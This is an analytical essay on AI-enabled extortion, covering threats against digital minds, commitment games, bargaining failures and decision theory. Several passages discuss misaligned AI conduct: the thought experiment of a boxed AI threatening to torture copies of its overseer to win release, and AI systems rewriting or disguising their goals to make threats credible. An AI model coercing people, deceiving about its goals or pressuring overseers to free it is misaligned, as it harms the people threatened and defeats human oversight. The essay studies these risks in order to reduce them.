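Some AI systems may work for people who care only about themselves. Tormenting strangers would not move such a person, and an AI that did what he wanted would not make concessions to save them. A coercer would have to find something he feared for himself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of possible AI-enabled extortion: revealing private information that AI surveillance has uncovered, and limiting the resources of a system that works for someone by hacking it. The coercer could also threaten the person with physical pain, but that would harm only one victim unless he also feared for copies of himself.

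An AI indifferent to suffering might still respond to threats against humans if it needed human approval. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI that wants a grader to score its behaviour highly. If the graders would mark it down for letting hostages suffer, it would have a reason to give in to the threat. But a coercer could probably get the same result more easily by tampering with the scores, and threatening hostages would stop working once the AI no longer needed anyone's approval.

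### Misread and hidden values

Coercers act on their beliefs about a target, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose a coercer thinks there is only a 10% chance that its target cares about suffering. For each unit of resources it commits to creating suffering, it demands 25 units, half the harm that the suffering would do to a target that cares. Such a target would comply and an indifferent one would refuse, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 25 − 0.9 × 1, or 1.6 units. If it threatened property instead and also demanded half the harm, it would gain 1.5 units, assuming that any target would comply. On these figures, the coercer should slightly prefer to threaten suffering, even though nine times out of ten the target would refuse and the coercer would have to create suffering that neither side minded.

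A coercer can threaten to cause suffering even if the target doesn't care about it, as long as the coercer thinks the target might. A mistaken coercer may be more likely to carry out its threat, because an indifferent target has no reason to give in. Such mistakes matter less if coercers can inspect a target's goals before committing to a threat.

Inspection could also give targets a reason to change their goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AGI might rewrite its goals to bargain better, make threats or resist blackmail. This would work only if other agents could see at least part of the new goals. The orthogonality thesis is the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Miller and colleagues think such rewriting conflicts with the thesis because a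 system's intelligence would influence how it changed its goals.

A system that cared about suffering might delete that concern, and let its rivals confirm the deletion, to escape threats that exploited it. This would make sense by the system's original values only if those threats would have caused more suffering than its later indifference would.

### Does concern for welfare invite threats?

The same reasoning implies that designers who make an AI system care about welfare also give coercers a way to pressure it. Critics can reply that indifferent systems cause suffering too, and that if every powerful system cared about welfare, few would be willing to create suffering to coerce others.

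The danger may be greatest when only some systems care. If one of ten equally powerful AI systems cares about welfare, there are nine pairs in which an indifferent system could threaten a caring one. There are 25 such pairs if five care, nine if nine care, and none if all ten care. Spreading concern for welfare could therefore create more opportunities for threats before it removed them. Each caring system would still become safer as more systems came to care, because it would face fewer possible coercers and have more potential allies.

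Baumann adds in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that spreading one's values makes coercers more likely to target those values, and he is unsure whether the deterrent effect of shared values outweighs this. He suggests that general disapproval of extortion may be more useful because it would also protect agents whose values few others share.

Concern for welfare also prevents suffering that has nothing to do with threats. Suppose an indifferent system would cause 10 units of suffering through its workers and simulations. A caring system would cause none, but it has a 1% chance of refusing a threat that the coercer then carries out. Concern reduces expected suffering unless the executed threat would cause more than 1,000 units. These numbers are invented, and a cosmic-scale threat could easily exceed 1,000 units, but the risk from threats still has to be weighed against the other suffering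 that concern prevents. A caring system would also be much less likely to torture hostages itself.

Making an AI system less spiteful could also make it easier to exploit, because rivals who do not fear it may offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues accept this risk for AI systems that share human values, but they still think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. They argue that rivals may not know what shaped the system's preferences, or may already have committed to their demands. Reducing spite is also most likely to make a difference when alignment fails, and a misaligned AI would have less human concern for coercers to exploit. Their point about what rivals know would be weaker if AI systems could read one another's goals accurately.

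### Would obedience to humans prevent conflict?

Designers could try to build an AI that does what its overseers want, which researchers call intent alignment, without making the AI itself care about suffering. Such an AI would still be vulnerable to threats, because overseers who would make concessions to prevent suffering would want it to do the same.

It might not prevent conflict in general either. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni examine conflicts that arise from decisions none of the human overseers would endorse after proper reflection. They exclude cases where overseers deliberately order an unjustified attack, since that is a problem of human motives.

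On their account, two things have to go wrong before intent-aligned systems fight such a conflict. First, an AI must lack some ability that cooperation requires, or misunderstand what its overseers want from a negotiation. For example, it might know how bad the overseers think a war would be but misjudge how they would want to reason about an unfamiliar bargaining problem. Second, consulting the overseers must fail to stop the conflict.

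An AI that wants to follow its overseers' wishes should normally check with them before doing anything irreversible. Checking might not help if the AI had already locked in a design that could not make credible commitments, or had unintentionally distorted the overseers' judgement. A catastrophe could also leave the overseers unable to correct the AI's mistakes. Clifton and colleagues conclude that intent alignment is not enough to rule out conflict.

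Someone could reply that aligned AI assistants will later solve these problems much faster than humans can now. Clifton and colleagues accept that researchers should give less priority to questions that can wait. But some bargaining decisions may come too early for such help, and AI systems might become impossible to correct before these assistants can contribute much.

They also argue that intent alignment may not be necessary to reduce conflict. If developers stop selecting AI systems by their scores against rivals, they remove one pressure towards spite, even if they fail to make the systems honest.

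Macé and colleagues say it is very unclear how an AI's goals would depend on its training if alignment failed. Early motives might not survive into a system's final goals, in which case removing competition early in training would achieve little. Clifton and colleagues think work on conflict deserves some share of AI safety research, but acknowledge that ordinary alignment research might reduce conflict more. A misaligned system without spite would still be indifferent to suffering, so it could threaten to cause it whenever that seemed the easiest way to achieve its goals.

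## Humans, uploads and simulated minds as hostages

Anyone who wants to threaten an agent that cares about welfare needs victims. Kidnappers have to capture people, but a coercer that can run minds on a computer could create its victims, and would not need to create any until the target refused. The number of people within the coercer's reach would then no longer limit the threat, though the target might doubt that the victims existed or felt anything.

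### Captured and manufactured hostages

| | Living human | Upload | Newly created mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the coercer | Capture, guards, food | One brain scan, then computing power | Design work, then computing power |
| Greatest number | The human population | As many copies as the hardware can run | As many as the hardware can run |
| Speed of experience | One year per year | Depends on the hardware | Depends on the hardware |
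| How long the coercer can hold it | A lifetime at most | As long as the hardware and backups last | As long as the hardware and backups last |
| Rescue | By force or ransom | Freeing one copy leaves the others | Freeing one copy leaves the others |
| Evidence that it exists | A phone call, a film, witnesses | Answers to personal questions, which don't reveal the number of copies | Inspection of the program and the computers |
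| Evidence that it feels | Hardly anyone doubts it | Its likeness to a human brain | Depends on the theory of consciousness |

To make an upload, a coercer must scan somebody's brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings, which nobody can yet do for a human. Copying the upload then takes only computing power. A coercer could also create new minds without a scan, but someone would have to design them, and the coercer could choose the design that produces the most suffering per unit of computing. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses digital minds that would resemble the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from others' sacrifices than the others lose. A mind that could suffer to the same superhuman degree would give a coercer great leverage over any target that gave its suffering proportionally greater weight.

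Copying also makes it harder for a target to be sure that paying a ransom will end the threat. A kidnapper who releases a human hostage has to capture someone else before making another demand, but a coercer that hands over an upload can keep a copy, and it has no obvious way to prove that none is left. Companies that pay criminals to delete stolen data face the same problem. A target that expects a second demand has less reason to meet the first, so the ability to make endless copies could weaken a threat as well as enlarge it.

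Someone who broke into the coercer's computers could try to rescue digital hostages by deleting every copy of them. A target that cared only about suffering might count that as a success, but an upload's family might call it killing. The rescuer would also have to find all the backups, which could be light years away.

Living humans would make useful hostages. Threatening them requires no new technology, and an AI system that serves particular people may give their welfare more weight than that of any number of uploaded or simulated strangers. But there are too few living humans for a threat on a cosmic scale, so the coercer would have to create more victims.

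### How many minds a computer could run

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. Estimates based on how neurons work suggested a figure between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

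A data centre with a million Nvidia H100s, a chip that AI companies bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024, could perform roughly 10^21 operations per second at peak. Dividing 10^21 by the operations per second that one mind requires gives the number of minds the data centre could run at human speed, which is also the number of mind-years they would live through each year.

| Operations per second for one mind | Mind-years per year |
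|---|---|
| 10^13 | 100 million |
| 10^15 | 1 million |
| 10^17 | 10,000 |
| 10^21 | 1 |

The result varies by a factor of 10,000 within the narrower range, and by a factor of 100 million if one mind needs 10^21. Across that wider range, the data centre could hold anything from a single prisoner to more people than live in most countries. Running the minds faster would not change the totals, because a thousand minds at a thousand times human speed use as much computing power as a million at human speed. But a coercer with a short deadline could use the extra speed to put a victim through years of pain in an afternoon.

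Even these bounds may be too narrow. Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, and having a brain's experiences might take more or less. A faithful upload might need far more detail than a system that only performed as well. Real programs also run well below a chip's peak speed. But a mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a human, so if the computation needed is proportional to the number of neurons, the same computers could run a thousand times as many mouse-like minds.

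A single data centre would be too small for an s-risk on any of these figures. Simulating the 10^25 unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example, at 10^15 operations per second each, would take 10^19 such data centres. On this estimate, a coercer with the right software could commit atrocities using today's quantity of hardware, but it could cause suffering on a cosmic scale only after a vast expansion.

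### Threatening someone with his own copies

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term "mind crime" for an AI mistreating morally relevant beings inside its own computations. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists blackmail as one reason an AI might simulate such beings. Another is to make people outside the AI unsure whether they are simulations themselves. Ordinary blackmail with simulated victims works only on a target that cares about them, but a selfish person who is unsure could also give in, because they might be one of the victims.

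Bostrom discussed mind crime alongside failures that end in human extinction. One member of the reading group objected to this grouping because people outside the computer could carry on as before and mind crime could happen more than once. Another thought an AI that mistreated simulated minds only until it matured might still be a success on balance, whereas one that never stopped could do more harm than good. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* applies the term more broadly, to the potential abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds.

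Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, which predates Bostrom's book, describes a threat that exploits a person's uncertainty about who he is. Dr. Evil is safe in a moon base and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences and is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates, but he can't tell whether he is one. Elga argues that he should consider the two possibilities equally likely, and therefore surrender.

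Elga supports the even split with a story about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. When Al wakes, he should give heads a 10% chance. Learning that he is the original should not change that, because the researchers would have made a duplicate either way. Elga's controversial claim is that Al should also stay at 10% if he learns only that either he is the original and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. The three claims are consistent only if Al gives 5% to being the original with heads, 45% to being the original with tails, and the same two figures to being the duplicate, for a total of 50% for each identity.

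To defend the controversial claim, Elga changes the story so that only the original wakes after heads and only the duplicate after tails. He argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin. Critics call this circular because Elga seems to assume the even split he is trying to prove. If Al had been fairly sure of waking as the original, then waking at all would be evidence of heads. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, also objects that such principles tend to confuse uncertainty with risk. Someone who has no idea which of two people he is may not be in the same position as someone facing a known 50% chance.

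In Stuart Armstrong's 2010 thought experiment *The AI in a box boxes you*, a man called Dave talks through a text terminal to an AI that cannot act on the outside world. The AI threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he releases it. The copies will relive his last five minutes, including this conversation, and only those who refuse to release the AI will be tortured. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box. If there are three million copies, Elga's principle implies that he should assign a probability of about one in three million to being outside.

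Three million copies suffering for a thousand years each comes to three billion mind-years. The data centre described above would need 3,000 years to simulate that at 10^15 operations per second per mind, and 30 years at the lowest figure, so Dave would have time to shut the AI down. The AI could reply that it will carry out the punishment later, if it escapes by some other route and acquires more computers. Making Dave doubt whether he is the original would take far less computing. At 10^15 operations per second per mind, the data centre could run three million copies through five minutes of experience in a quarter of an hour.

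Another reply is that an AI could not reconstruct Dave's brain from a typed conversation. Elga's argument does not cover that case, because it assumes that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch. The reply may not comfort Dave much, because if the AI can invent memories, he has no independent way to check his own.

As a third reply, Dave could resolve to have a friendlier AI later run far more copies of the same scene and reward those who refuse. Someone in his position would then be much more likely to be rewarded than tortured. This would not help a person who thinks no reward can make up for a thousand years of torture.

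Many people answer that they would switch the AI off, and that an AI able to predict this would never make the threat, but it might predict that some people will waver. A more basic problem for the AI is that the copies cannot release it. Once the real Dave has refused, torturing them uses computing power and gains nothing, unless the AI has bound itself to do it or wants a reputation for carrying out its threats. It would do better to claim to have copies without making any.

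### Bluffs and proof

Both thought experiments rule out this possibility by assumption. Dr. Evil knows that the Philosophy Defense Force never misleads anyone, and Armstrong adds a version in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. A real target would have to ask whether the coercer has the programs and hardware it claims, and whether the programs would feel anything. Playing a recording of screams takes almost no computing power, and running a program that imitates a person in agony might take much less than simulating a mind that is in agony.

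A target needs more proof before giving in to a larger demand. Suppose the target values the threatened suffering at minus 50 units, and the coercer is certain to carry out the threat if it can. The target does better by giving in to a demand for 2 units if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 4%, so a bluff may be enough. For a demand of 25 units, that chance must exceed 50%, and a target that has met many bluffers will want evidence. Once some coercers can supply evidence, those who don't will look like bluffers, so all of them will be under pressure to supply it.

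Baumann mentions in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that a coercer can carry out part of a threat to show commitment. With digital hostages, this would mean making some of them suffer while the target watches. A target could check a coercer's claim to be running a million tormented minds by inspecting 100 of the programs at random. If fewer than 97% of the million were genuine, there would be less than a 5% chance that all 100 were. The inspection would cause the suffering of those 100 minds, assuming the coercer runs them only for that purpose.

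Inspections could reduce total suffering. An inspection causes one ten-thousandth of the threatened harm, so there would be a net reduction if the target would otherwise dismiss a genuine threat and see it carried out in more than one in 10,000 cases. But if a target gives in when it sees proof, coercers who would otherwise have bluffed or made no threat would have a reason to build real hostages. A target that could credibly refuse to look at any evidence might deter them, but it could not then distinguish a bluff from a threat by a coercer that had already committed itself.

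A coercer may be able to prove its threat without hurting anyone. It might be enough to reveal the program it would make suffer and the computers that would run it, since these show what the coercer could do. The target could also ask for the program to be run in a pleasant state, which would test whether it had experiences at all, though not whether it could suffer. If the two AI systems can read each other's code, the target might be able to confirm that the coercer is committed to creating suffering after a refusal, which would make a demonstration unnecessary.

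Judging whether a program feels is much harder than confirming that it exists. Yudkowsky has proposed looking for a "nonperson predicate", a test that identifies some programs as definitely not persons and leaves the rest unclassified. Such a test could expose some fake hostages but could never confirm that a hostage was a person, and nobody has a good one. Asking an AI system to work out whether a program is a person is also dangerous, because the system might run models detailed enough to be persons themselves.

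Humans facing a superintelligent coercer would struggle to verify anything, because it could fake whatever they asked to see. This gives the coercer less reason to create suffering as proof, since a convincing fake would get the same concessions with fewer resources. Real demonstrations make the most sense between systems of similar ability, where the target could detect a fake.

### Whether digital minds can suffer

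If no program can suffer, the largest threats would have no victims. A coercer could still hurt living humans and animals, and could breed more of them. But unlike programs, they need food, space and time to grow, and cannot be copied in seconds. Harming them on a cosmic scale would require something like the settlement of many planets. The case for threats as a leading source of suffering therefore depends heavily, though not completely, on digital sentience.

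In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on features of living organisms, so a computer would not become conscious just by running a sufficiently intelligent program. Even an exact simulation of a brain might then not be conscious. In *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Tom McClelland argues that we cannot tell from the available evidence whether an AI system could be conscious. If he is right, a coercer could let others inspect all its code and still be unable to prove that its hostages felt anything.

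*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* says that digital minds may become practical in the foreseeable future and might, to a very limited extent, exist already. Surveys suggest that many specialists also consider future digital minds plausible. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's median answers were 30% and 60%.

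Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*, also from 2025. The median answers were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, 20% that one will exist by 2030 and 65% by 2100. The sample was small and included people who study digital minds professionally and probably take the idea more seriously than most. Both surveys also asked about experience in general, so their estimates cover systems that experience colours or sounds but never pain, which would be useless as hostages.

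These opinions are poor evidence about consciousness, but they give some indication of how targets might behave. A target that gave a 90% chance to digital minds being able to suffer would treat a threatened harm of 50 units as one of 45, so its doubts about whether such suffering is possible would hardly protect it. Doubts about whether a particular program can suffer could protect it much more. But if the target wrongly felt sure that the hostages were empty imitations, it would refuse, and a coercer committed to punishing refusal would then make them suffer. A target that made the opposite mistake would give up its resources to save programs that felt nothing.

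## Would capable agents carry out their threats?

Once a target has refused, carrying out the threat only leaves the coercer worse off, just as the food blogger had nothing to gain by publishing his review after the restaurant owner refused. Anyone who expects executed threats to cause vast suffering therefore has to explain why an intelligent system would do something that seems pointless.

### Reasons to punish a refusal

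The usual explanation for carrying out a costly threat is that the coercer bound itself earlier, when doing so still looked profitable. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by Schelling, who argued that a bargainer has to commit himself to a conditional choice. The commitment must be conditional because a coercer that would do the harm anyway gives its target no reason to comply. Suppose a coercer would gain 30 units if its target complied and lose 10 by punishing a refusal. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the target will comply, binding itself is worth 22 units in expectation. If the target refuses, the coercer may regret the commitment but can no longer back out.

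An AI system might bind itself to its threats by rewriting its own goals. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could give itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, and they quote a 2008 proposal by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that a system might add a taste for revenge to deter attackers. Such a system would lose nothing, as measured by its new goals, when it punished others for refusing its demands. But it would serve its original goals even better by only appearing to change, so others have reason to suspect that a hidden mechanism will restore those goals. If they are wrong, they may refuse its demands, and the system will then punish them.

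A coercer can also delegate the punishment to a successor that wants to carry it out or has no authority to call it off. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* mentions subagents bound to instructions that other parties can audit. Delegation adds the risk of mistakes, since a delegate could punish a target that had complied. Hammond and colleagues warn that delegation takes humans out of the decision, and give the example of a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system.

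Some agents might not need any such device. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that targets could ignore threats from an agent that judges each act only by its consequences and cannot bind itself. But an "updateless" agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own position, might carry out a threat without being forced to. Baumann adds that such an agent might instead refrain from extortion, if it believes that others reason as it does and that it could as easily have been the target.

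Reputation can give a coercer a reason to carry out a threat even when nothing binds it to do so. If the coercer loses 10 units by punishing one refusal, but the punishment makes each of 20 later targets give up one more unit to it, the coercer comes out 10 units ahead. This requires later targets who learn about the punishment. Two systems dividing all the reachable galaxies might have no later targets, so reputation may be weakest when the stakes are largest. Miller and colleagues add that reputation matters less to an agent that can rewrite its goals, because it could break its word and then regain trust by changing itself. Reputation looks most likely to matter in early disputes between many systems of similar strength.

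### A game with a private loss

A coercer that has bound itself to carry out its threat would punish a refusal, but that does not explain why a target that knows the coercer is bound would refuse. The target might refuse because the coercer does not know how much the target minds the threatened harm, and asks for too much.

Suppose that the target would lose somewhere between 0 and 100 units if the coercer carried out the threat. Every amount in that range is equally likely, and only the target knows the true figure. The coercer has bound itself to punish a refusal, which would cost it 10 units. It makes a single demand, d, and the target pays if its loss would exceed d. The target therefore pays with probability (100 − d)/100 and refuses with probability d/100, so the coercer's expected gain is

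d × (100 − d)/100 − 10 × d/100 = d(90 − d)/100.

This expression is zero when d is 0 or 90, and highest when d is 45. With a demand of 45, the target refuses 45% of the time and the coercer's expected gain is 45 × 45/100, or 20.25 units. With a demand of 10, the target would refuse only 10% of the time, but the expected gain would fall to 8 units. The coercer therefore carries out almost half of its threats, even though neither side is irrational or mistaken about the odds.

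If the coercer knew the target's loss, it would demand slightly less than that amount, and the target would always pay.

| | Loss private | Loss public |
|---|---|---|
| Threats executed | 45% | None |
| Target's average payment | 24.75 | About 50 |
| Target's average loss from executed threats | 10.1 | 0 |
| Target's total expected loss | About 35 | About 50 |
| Coercer's expected gain | 20.25 | About 50 |

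Keeping losses private wastes about 15 units on average, which the two sides could in principle have shared. But no target gains by disclosing its loss. A target that would lose 20 refuses to pay and loses 20 if it keeps the figure private, and pays almost 20 if it reveals it. A target that would lose 80 pays 45 if it keeps the figure private and almost 80 if it reveals it.

The 45% depends heavily on the assumptions, including that some targets hardly mind the harm, so it is not a forecast. If the coercer instead knew that the target's loss was at least 45, with every amount from 45 to 100 equally likely, its best demand would be 45 and no target would refuse. A coercer can therefore avoid carrying out threats without knowing its target's exact loss, as long as it can rule out targets that mind very little.

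The best demand and the refusal rate also depend on how much the threatener loses by punishing. If it lost 60 units instead of 10, the best demand would fall to 20 and 20% of targets would refuse. If it lost nothing, the best demand would be 50 and half of the targets would refuse. Threats to create suffering may be close to this last case because of their high leverage.

The coercer also makes only one offer. If it could lower its demand after a refusal, targets would refuse and wait for the lower one, so it has a reason to commit to its first demand.

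Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a real-world parallel. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright (2020), in *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences*, surveyed 149 people, mostly at a British university, about how much their files were worth to them. They calculated that a criminal who had to charge everyone the same would earn the most by demanding about £950. Roughly 90% of victims would refuse, but the criminal would still collect an average of £99 per victim. A demand of £150 would persuade over 40% to pay but bring in only about £60 per victim. The sample was small and the answers were hypothetical. Ransomware criminals also have an easier task than the coercer in the game, because they have already locked the files and can punish a refusal by doing nothing.

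Hernandez-Castro and colleagues found that if criminals could tell which victims valued their files most, they would earn more money, and more victims would recover their files. This matches the difference between private and public losses in the game, though many victims would still refuse to pay criminals with such limited information.

The game could make executed threats look less harmful than they would be. Only targets that would lose less than 45 units refuse, and they lose 22.5 units on average. But if the threat is to create suffering, the victims suffer just as much when the target hardly minds, which is when the coercer carries out its threat.

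### How rational agents reach costly conflict

Clifton and colleagues gave a more general account in 2022. They call an agent rational if it maximises its expected utility given its beliefs, which may be wrong. Their account builds on work by the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why states fight when both would prefer a settlement. Fearon assumed that the parties would reach a peaceful equilibrium if one existed. Clifton, in his part of the sequence, drops this assumption and argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, costly conflict between rational agents must come from private information, an inability to commit to peace, or a failure to coordinate. For threats, the most important coordination failure is a clash of incompatible commitments.

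Private information causes conflict only if the agents cannot or will not disclose it. In the game, targets have no incentive to disclose it, but a small change can give them one. Suppose the coercer promises to demand one unit less than any loss that a target proves. Targets with losses below 46 now gain by proving them. The coercer can infer that those who stay silent have more to lose, so it raises its demand on them to 46. Targets with losses between 46 and 47 then gain by disclosing too, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until everyone has disclosed. No threats are then carried out, but targets with large losses pay far more than before.

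Disclosure carries other risks. Clifton considers an agent that cannot show its strength without revealing a weakness an opponent could exploit. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a broad class of zero-sum games. If public advice always lets a defender work out its best strategy, an attacker with at least as much computing ability can work out its own best strategy too. A target of coercion that publishes its defences takes a similar risk, although coercion is not zero-sum, since both sides can lose when a threat is carried out.

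Clifton proposes conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals information only after the other side commits to using it in a particular way. Two AI systems could make copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what the systems need to reach a bargain. In the game, the coercer could commit to take half of any proven loss below 45 and to demand 45 from everyone else. No target would be worse off than when losses were private, and many would be better off. The coercer's expected gain would rise from about 20 units to 30, and it would never have to carry out a threat. Clifton cites a proof that agents capable of both conditional disclosure and commitment always have an efficient equilibrium available. But the larger gain would also make coercion more attractive.

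A target may refuse a demand it would otherwise meet if the coercer cannot commit to leaving it alone afterwards. Suppose the target expects later demands to take another 20 units from it. It now pays only if its loss exceeds d + 20. The coercer's best demand falls to 35, but the target refuses 55% of the time instead of 45%. The coercer's expected gain roughly halves, to 10.25 units, so it too would benefit from a believable promise to stop. A coercer that can commit to punishing but not to stopping may therefore carry out more of its threats than one that can commit to both.

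Agents that are fully able to commit can still make incompatible commitments. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

Whether this is a sensible risk depends on how likely each system thinks it is that its rival has locked in. Suppose two flexible systems would split the resource evenly, a flexible system would accept 40% from one that had locked in 60%, and two locked-in systems would fight and get nothing. A system that sees a 10% chance that its rival has locked in can expect 54% of the resource by locking in and 49% by staying flexible. Locking in is the better choice whenever a system puts that chance below 20%, and if both systems reason this way, they are certain to fight. Correct beliefs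 would not remove the danger entirely. If each system really did lock in 20% of the time, both would do so in one dispute out of 25.

How much suffering follows depends on what each party has committed to do if its demand is refused. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one system demands half of the influence over a successor's values, whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it does not get it. The first system has made no threat, but its inflexible demand is enough to set off the device. If the second system had instead committed to tormenting digital minds, the same clash would lead it to carry out a value-targeted threat.

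The systems could make their commitments conditional, with each demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts this would always work, because a rival that knows a system will back down has a reason to demand more. Clifton suggests a hierarchy in which incompatible commitments trigger another round of bargaining, as does any clash in that round. This would help only if the systems had agreed to the procedure before making commitments that ruled it out. It could also fail if they made incompatible demands about how to run the later rounds.

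### Why advanced AI might still fail to settle

Optimists expect advanced AI systems to be so good at making commitments and disclosing information that they will nearly always settle. Clifton agrees that these abilities could prevent many conflicts, but gives several reasons why systems might lack them or not use them when they matter.

The most immediate reason is the pressure, early in the development of AGI, not to fall behind while designing a more transparent successor. This seems plausible if power shifts quickly, which Goldstein expects could happen because steady increases in data and computing power sometimes produce sudden jumps in ability. However, the same pressure would make threats harder to use, because a system too opaque to prove its peaceful intentions would also struggle to prove that it had committed to punishing a refusal. Knowing this, it might make no threat, or it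 might commit anyway and not be believed, which is more dangerous. Early systems would probably also control too little to cause suffering on a cosmic scale, unless they left behind commitments that their more powerful successors had to honour.

AI systems might also become able to start a war before they become able to avoid one. This happened with the United States and the Soviet Union, which could destroy each other's cities for decades before they agreed in 1987 to let inspectors visit each other's missile sites. They avoided a nuclear war during that time, so developing these abilities in the wrong order makes conflict possible without making it likely. Clifton claims only that early AGIs may not be much better than humans at solving these problems. If so, they would be about as prone to conflict as states are until their ability to avoid war caught up with their ability to start one.

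The remaining reason is that some information may be too complex to disclose, however advanced the systems are. A future civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that others could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations of its behaviour. They might also be unable to confirm that the civilisation had revealed the truth. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes a similar difficulty on a smaller scale, which is that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, and this may be impractical.

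This reason is the most speculative, but it would matter most if correct, because it would apply to mature civilisations with the resources to commit an astronomical atrocity. But bargainers can often manage with rough information. To avoid every refusal in the game, the coercer needed to know only that the target's loss was at least 45. Limits on computation would therefore lead to executed threats only if they left the coercer very unsure about its target, or stopped the two sides from verifying each other's commitments.

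Incompatible commitments would remain a danger even without any of these problems, for instance between mature systems light-years apart.

### When better commitments do more harm

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it helps agents make threats as well as keep contracts. They point out that ransomware would work better if its operators could credibly promise to restore a victim's files after payment.

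The game can show how greater credibility could increase harm. Suppose the coercer punishes only some refusals, and the target knows how often. The coercer then does best to lower its demand in proportion, which leaves the refusal rate at 45%. Suppose also that the coercer loses 5 units whenever it makes a threat, whatever the target does, because others trust it less afterwards.

| Chance that the coercer punishes a refusal | Best demand | Expected gain before the cost of threatening | Worth threatening? | Disputes that end in an executed threat |
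|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 4.05 | No | None |
| 50% | 22.5 | 10.1 | Yes | 22.5% |
| 100% | 45 | 20.25 | Yes | 45% |

A coercer with low credibility makes no threats. As its credibility improves, threats become profitable and it carries out more of them. Clifton's warning about small improvements in commitment is based on this kind of effect, and he says some of CLR's internal models support the warning.

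Greater credibility can also reduce harm, particularly when a coercer has already committed to a threat and its target doubts this. Suppose the coercer is certain to punish a refusal and demands 45, but the target thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will act. The target pays only if its loss would exceed 90, so it refuses 90% of the time, and the coercer carries out the threat each time. Convincing the target that the existing commitment is real would halve the number of threats carried out.

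Executed threats fall most when agents can commit to restraint and safely disclose private information, as in the bargain where the coercer took half of any proven loss below 45. That bargain depends on the coercer keeping its promise after it learns how much the target would pay. If AI systems can bind themselves to punishments long before they can make and verify such promises, better commitment abilities could increase executed threats for some time before reducing them.

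## Would refusing or deflecting threats remove the harm?

In the game with a private loss, the target decided case by case and gave in whenever its loss would exceed the demand. It could instead choose a policy before anyone threatens it. It might resolve never to give in, hoping that coercers will leave it alone, or arrange for threats to be directed at something nobody minds losing.

### Never paying

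Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a blackmailer who has written a program to publish a secret online, which would cost her and her victim $1 million each. Once she starts the program, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it will bring about from now on. By that standard, a victim who has just received the blackmail letter should pay, since $1,000 is far less than $1 million. Under functional decision theory, she instead asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, given that the blackmailer's prediction depends on the same procedure. She should refuse, because the blackmailer never starts the program if the procedure's output is "refuse". She should also refuse under updateless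 decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009.

The argument relies heavily on accurate prediction. Suppose the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay and, by mistake, a fraction e of those who would not. Payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose e × $1 million on average, so refusing is the better policy only if e is below 0.1%. In general, e has to be smaller than the demand divided by the harm. Refusing is therefore riskiest when the demand is small and the threatened harm is large.

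An agent that refuses threats also has to recognise them. Suppose a system that is indifferent to welfare runs a billion digital workers who suffer, and offers to redesign them for a fee. This is the sort of trade that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for if the system built the workers because they are productive, but it is extortion if the system built them because it expected somebody to pay for their relief. The two cases differ only in what the system would have done if nobody had been willing to pay, which the target cannot observe. If the target pays, coercers will learn to disguise their threats as businesses, but if it refuses, it may pass up a chance to end the workers' suffering.

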